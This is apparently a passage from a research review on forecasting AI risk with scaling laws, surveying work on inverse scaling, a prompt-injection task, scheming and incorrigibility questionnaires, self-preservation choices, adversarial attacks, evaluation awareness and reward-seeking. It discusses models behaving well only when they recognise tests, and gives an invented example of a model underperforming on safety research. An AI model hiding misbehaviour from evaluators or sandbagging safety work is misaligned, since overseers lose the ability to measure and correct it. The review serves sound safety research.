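BNSL produces a single curve, with no indication of how far to trust it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces a range of likely values instead. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with breaks and some with a temporary rise in error, and trained a transformer to predict the rest of each curve from its earlier points. Given the first part of a real curve, the transformer estimates how probable each later value is.

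They compared its predictions with BNSL's on several collections of curves. The figures are average errors on a logarithmic scale, so 0.03 means a prediction is typically off by about 3 percent.

| Curves | BNSL | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language tasks | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Large language models' training curves | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| Double descent | 0.047 | 0.034 |

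On the large language models' curves, BNSL did worse than all four older equations in the comparison, including the simple power law. This is a useful check on the benchmark wins that Caballero and colleagues reported, because the extra constants that let BNSL bend can also let it fit noise.

The Bayesian method's ranges do not cover the danger that worries Caballero most. Lee and colleagues considered unexpected future breaks too hard to predict, so they did not train the transformer to forecast that a falling error curve would later turn upward. When they tested it on a double descent curve that was still falling, it missed the coming rise, which they describe as the method's only apparent failure. They also assumed that any rise in error would eventually reverse. This is reasonable for double descent, but for a safety metric it could make a lasting deterioration look temporary.

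In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study, looking for a straight-line relationship between a model's score and a simple transformation of its pretraining loss, the error it makes when predicting text. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. The others got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

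This is strong evidence against extending straight lines, but it does not directly test BNSL, which can represent jumps and changes of direction. No equation, however, will help much with a task whose scores show no trend. Lourie and colleagues cite Caballero's 2022 equation when they explain that extrapolation fails on curves with breaks because the function that describes the curve before a break does not apply after it.

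Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that used a test of common-sense questions. Scores changed direction in one study and improved cleanly in the other, even though both trained models on some of the same collections of text. The setups differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. A curve for honesty might also apply to only one question format, in which case researchers would have to keep the test fixed and check that the trend held under reasonable changes to it. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing data from two projects and that better techniques may overcome these problems.

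*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies the diversity of scaling behaviors as a major obstacle to extrapolation, so it tries to forecast without assuming a fixed equation. This challenges Caballero's premise that one family of equations is enough.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compared both of Caballero's equations with simpler ones on models that predict the consequences of a robot's actions. The researchers fitted each equation to results from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. A "second-order" power law with four constants was the most accurate. Its slope changes steadily with compute instead of at a break.

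| Equation | Extrapolation error, real robot (×10⁻³) | Extrapolation error, simulation (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a constant | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| UNSL | 1.4 | 5.7 |

BNSL beat the ordinary power law on both tests, while UNSL did worse than the power law in simulation. Zholus and colleagues tested one family of models and used the held-out results to choose their preferred equation, so they have not shown that the second-order law is better in general. But the comparison shows that a curve can bend without BNSL's extra constants.

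The same project also shows that a smooth upstream curve may be of little use for predicting a particular ability. The models' prediction error fell smoothly with compute, but no model could push an object toward a target until training compute reached about 10²² operations. Beyond that point, all of them began to succeed. Forecasting this skill would have required testing models near the threshold on pushing objects.

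### Who can afford to see ahead

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the need for many training runs favors organizations with more compute. Another reason to expect high compute requirements, according to the appendix to their 2022 paper, is that results generally vary more between seeds when researchers scale the number of parameters than when they scale, for example, the amount of training data.

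Judging by the addition experiment, the inequality is worse than a shortage of samples alone would make it. A university can compensate for noise by training many small models, but if a sharp break lies at a hundred billion parameters, no number of one-billion-parameter runs will reveal it. Only an organization able to train models near that size could collect the necessary data, and it would probably be one of those building the systems in question. Outside researchers could check its forecast only if it shared its results.

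## Measurements of harmful and deceptive behavior across scale

Caballero's forecasts require tests that measure the properties he cares about and scores that follow a regular curve. Other researchers have published measurements relevant to both requirements. The main studies of how harmful behavior changes with scale do not cite him, except for one on adversarial robustness that briefly mentions BNSL.

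### Worsening trends that turned around

The Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest behind *Inverse Scaling*, received 99 submissions. The organizers tested them on language models whose training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and gave prizes to 11 tasks on which larger models tended to do worse. They awarded none of the top prizes, largely because no task convincingly showed that the failure would matter in the real world.

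In one winning task, models complete sentences such as "A beagle is not a type of ...", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered at random. Many larger models matched related words, such as "beagle" and "dog", without accounting for the "not", and scored below chance. The organizers call this easier matching problem a distractor task, because a model that has learned to solve it gets the real question wrong.

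Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks (a U-shaped curve), kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that only the largest models could ignore the distractor and do the real task.

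A worsening trend in small models is therefore weak evidence that large ones will be worse still. Counting on a recovery would be just as risky, since on many of the tasks with U-shaped trends the largest PaLM model was no better than the smallest. The trend also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, performance on all four tasks that had kept getting worse with scale became U-shaped or flat.

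The contest also produced an example of the reversal that worries Caballero most. In the prompt injection task, a model must repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying instructions inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then declined as larger models started to obey the instructions. Anyone who had tested only smaller models would have expected the improvement to continue. The score may exaggerate the decline because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the right word, so it gets worse when a model becomes more confident in a wrong one.

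Both papers describe the shapes of these curves, but neither tests whether an equation could have predicted their reversals. *Inverse Scaling* reports that on a task where models must copy text without correcting its mistakes, the trend reversed more than once while a single model was training.

Newer models still show inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse, in model families that reach 405 billion parameters. Some of these results could be due to chance, since any large benchmark will contain problems that larger models happen to get wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows that using more computing power to answer can also make models do worse on some tasks.

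### Agreement with risky statements

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, William Held and colleagues measured behaviors closer to those Caballero names. They trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations of compute. They then tested the models on 154 sets of questions from Anthropic about risky behavior, which they grouped into five clusters: self-improvement, influence, self-replication, scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction). Each model's score is the average probability it gives to the risky answer.

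The first three risks increased with compute. Scheming and incorrigibility stayed flat or declined:

| Training text | Scheming, change per tenfold compute | Incorrigibility, change per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 points | −0.03 points |
| DCLM | −0.06 points | −0.29 points |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 points | −0.39 points |

Held and colleagues also compared each cluster with self-improvement, using a power law for the ratio of the two errors:

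$$G(F) = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

*F* is compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. "Error" here means how unlikely the risky answer is under the model. If Δβ is positive, the risk grows more slowly than self-improvement. A Δβ of 0.05 would raise the ratio by 26 percent over the experiment's hundredfold range of compute.

These results support the idea that some risk measures vary smoothly with scale, but they are a weak basis for forecasting scheming in advanced systems. The largest change in the table adds up to less than one percentage point over the whole range. The models were trained only to predict text, and the largest PaLM model used about 25,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. A power law also cannot change direction, but results on prompt injection got worse only beyond 10²¹ operations. Held and colleagues checked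 their forecasts of exam accuracy against other developers' models but report no such test for the risk clusters.

Agreeing with a statement about scheming is different from scheming. A model could give the risky answer because its training data included many stories about dangerous AI, or give the safe one because it has learned what people want to hear.

### Forecasting rare failures from fewer queries

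Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the best forecasting test in this area, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They kept the model fixed and scaled the number of queries, asking how the model's worst failure changes as that number grows. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users may send billions, so a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen in use.

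A model's answers vary, so the same query may produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimated it for each test query, looked at the highest values, and fitted a curve that is equivalent to:

$$-\log Q(n) = k n^{-s}$$

Only one query in *n* has an elicitation probability above *Q*(*n*), so *Q*(*n*) approximates the highest elicitation probability to expect from *n* queries. The constants *k* and *s* come from the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

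Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. The curve then predicts a harmful answer about once in 500 attempts for the worst query in 10,000, and about once in 60 for the worst in 100,000. The developer could forecast this risk even though no test had produced a harmful answer.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses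 were large.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere. For the worst instructions, the predicted probability was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a warning would be most useful. They used multiple-choice questions and caution that models may act differently in open-ended situations.

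This is good evidence that researchers can forecast some dangerous behavior before they see it. The held-out query sets were up to 1,000 times larger than the ones used to fit the curve. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and it forecasts the behavior of the same model, not a larger one. To bring it closer to Caballero's programme, researchers could fit the curve to models of several sizes and check whether *k* and *s* change predictably.

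### Adversarial robustness

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites BNSL as one of several sources showing that larger vision models are more robust, then tests whether the same is true of language models. The study used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognizing spam. The main attack adds a short string of text to the input and repeatedly adjusts that string until the model makes a mistake.

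Size alone did not reliably protect models from the attack. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

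The results were much more regular when Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's compute. The attack success rate rose smoothly with compute, both for ordinary models and for ones trained to resist attacks. At every model size they studied, if a defender doubled the compute used for that training, an attacker would need less than double the compute to restore a 2 percent success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the upper hand. Howe and colleagues say this depends on the trend continuing, and they had no larger models on which to test it.

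Later studies also find that the answer depends on the attack:

- Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The success rate of an attack that uses the model's internal gradients fell from 99 to 73 percent. For cheap attacks based on ready-made prompts, it fell only from 99 to 94 percent.
- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score other models' answers. Inserted sentences fooled the larger ones more often, and the middle size was generally the most robust.
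- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports that models with more capacity cope better with wrongly labelled examples in a prompt, based on a comparison of 21 models. Even there, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one with 7 billion.

Image models give a cleaner trend. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the average success rate of several kinds of image distortion, in percent, as:

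$$\text{ASR} = -13.39 \log_{10}(x) + 141.18$$

If *x* is the number of parameters, each tenfold increase lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The line reaches zero at roughly 35 billion parameters and gives impossible negative rates beyond that, so the real curve must bend somewhere. An equation like Caballero's could help here if the researchers had data near the bend.

These results make it hard to describe robustness with a single scaling curve. A forecaster has to specify the attack, the attacker's budget and the model's training. In the Tulu 3 family of 8-billion-parameter models, for example, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that ready-made attack prompts succeeded 50 percent of the time after the first stage of alignment training and 90 percent after the last.

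### When a model can recognize a test

All of these measurements depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. Caballero raised this problem in The Inside View. To call alignment a downstream scaling problem, he said, is to assume that researchers have the right downstream test. If an AI system is deceptive and plans a "treacherous turn", meaning that it behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, it is hard to know what to measure. Thought experiments can suggest what to measure, and they led him to controllability and interpretability. He also mentioned the view that researchers need better interpretability to find the "deception circuits" inside a network.

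Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report that it follows a power law in model size, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, they built a linear probe, a simple formula used to classify prompts as tests or ordinary use from the model's internal activity. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

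Chaudhary and colleagues say that the law "enables forecasting deceptive behavior", but their evidence does not show this. They give no constants for the power law and do not test it on larger held-out models. They excluded the Qwen family because of its unusual results and possible earlier exposure to test data, and their appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the trend. They also kept only the best probe from each model, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they usually have more layers.

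*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, which a model could get right half the time by guessing.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
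| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Neither family shows a steady increase, and in Gemma 2 both measures fall. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test. These results count heavily against a universal power law. They are less decisive about whether some bending curve fits each family, because each family has only one model at each size and differences between training runs could explain some of the changes between sizes.

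The ability is common, although its trend is unclear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probe scores above 0.7 for all six newer open-weight models it covers, which have 7 billion to 49 billion parameters.

Evaluation awareness could make a measured curve move in the opposite direction from real behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* in ordinary use, recognizes a fraction *q* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. The measured rate is then *r*(1 − *q*). In this invented example, the real rate doubles with each tenfold increase in size:

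| Parameters | Real misbehavior | Tests recognized | Measured misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| 100 billion | 40% | 90% | 4% |

The measured curve is smooth, and BNSL might extrapolate it very accurately. The forecast would still be wrong about the thing that matters.

Researchers could estimate *q* and divide the measured rate by 1 − *q* to recover the real rate, but when the model recognizes most tests, a small error in *q* produces a large error in the result. If the measured rate is 4 percent and *q* is between 85 and 95 percent, the real rate is between 27 and 80 percent.

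Interpretability might help by showing what a model has detected without relying on its answers. But a probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the model uses it. Manek found that the smallest Llama 3.2 model had the highest probe score of all 11 models, at 0.873, yet its answers were close to chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is adjusting its behavior, and a probe for deception would need a separate check that it tracks deceptive acts.

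### Changes during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer a more promising way around evaluation awareness. They asked whether models try to please whatever grades them during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Telling a model which coding style its grader prefers is not enough to answer this, because a model that then uses the style might be seeking reward or might assume that the user wants it too.

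Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two motives conflict. They used artificial documents to train models to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another, then observed which belief the models acted on. Because the beliefs come from earlier training, the test prompt doesn't have to mention them. The group suggests using the same approach for other traits that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. The approach works only if the model absorbs the beliefs, and the extra training could change its behavior in other ways.

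Researchers could apply the method to checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning to track how a worrying motive changes with the amount of training, which developers control. UNSL already takes training steps as an input, so researchers could fit a curve to the early checkpoints and test whether it predicts the later ones. A single training run would not be enough to show that another model would follow the same trend.

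Reinforcement learning can also cause reversals. *Inverse Scaling* describes overoptimization, in which training a model to maximize an imperfect measure of what its developers want first improves its behavior and then makes it worse.

The variety of training tasks may matter as well as the amount of training, since pleasing the grader is a strategy that could work on many different tasks. If a developer made training both longer and more varied, a curve fitted to compute alone would not capture the effect of variety.

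A failure that first appears in a new generation of models would be harder to forecast. Suppose a developer gives two successive models matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities research. The older model does equally well on both. The newer one completes 16 percent of the capabilities tasks but only 10 percent of the safety tasks.

No curve fitted to earlier models could predict this invented result with any confidence. The gap was about zero in the previous model, so there is almost no trend to extrapolate. Data from well before a sharp break have the same problem. Successive models also differ in more than scale, so it isn't clear which variable to plot on the horizontal axis.

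Researchers could more plausibly forecast the gap from within the training run if it grew gradually during reinforcement learning. They might then detect it while it was still small by running the matched tasks on early versions of the model. If the items are independent, about 250 under each framing are enough to distinguish a gap of six percentage points from noise, but a gap of one point requires about 10,000 under each. The researchers would also need to think of comparing safety research with capabilities research.
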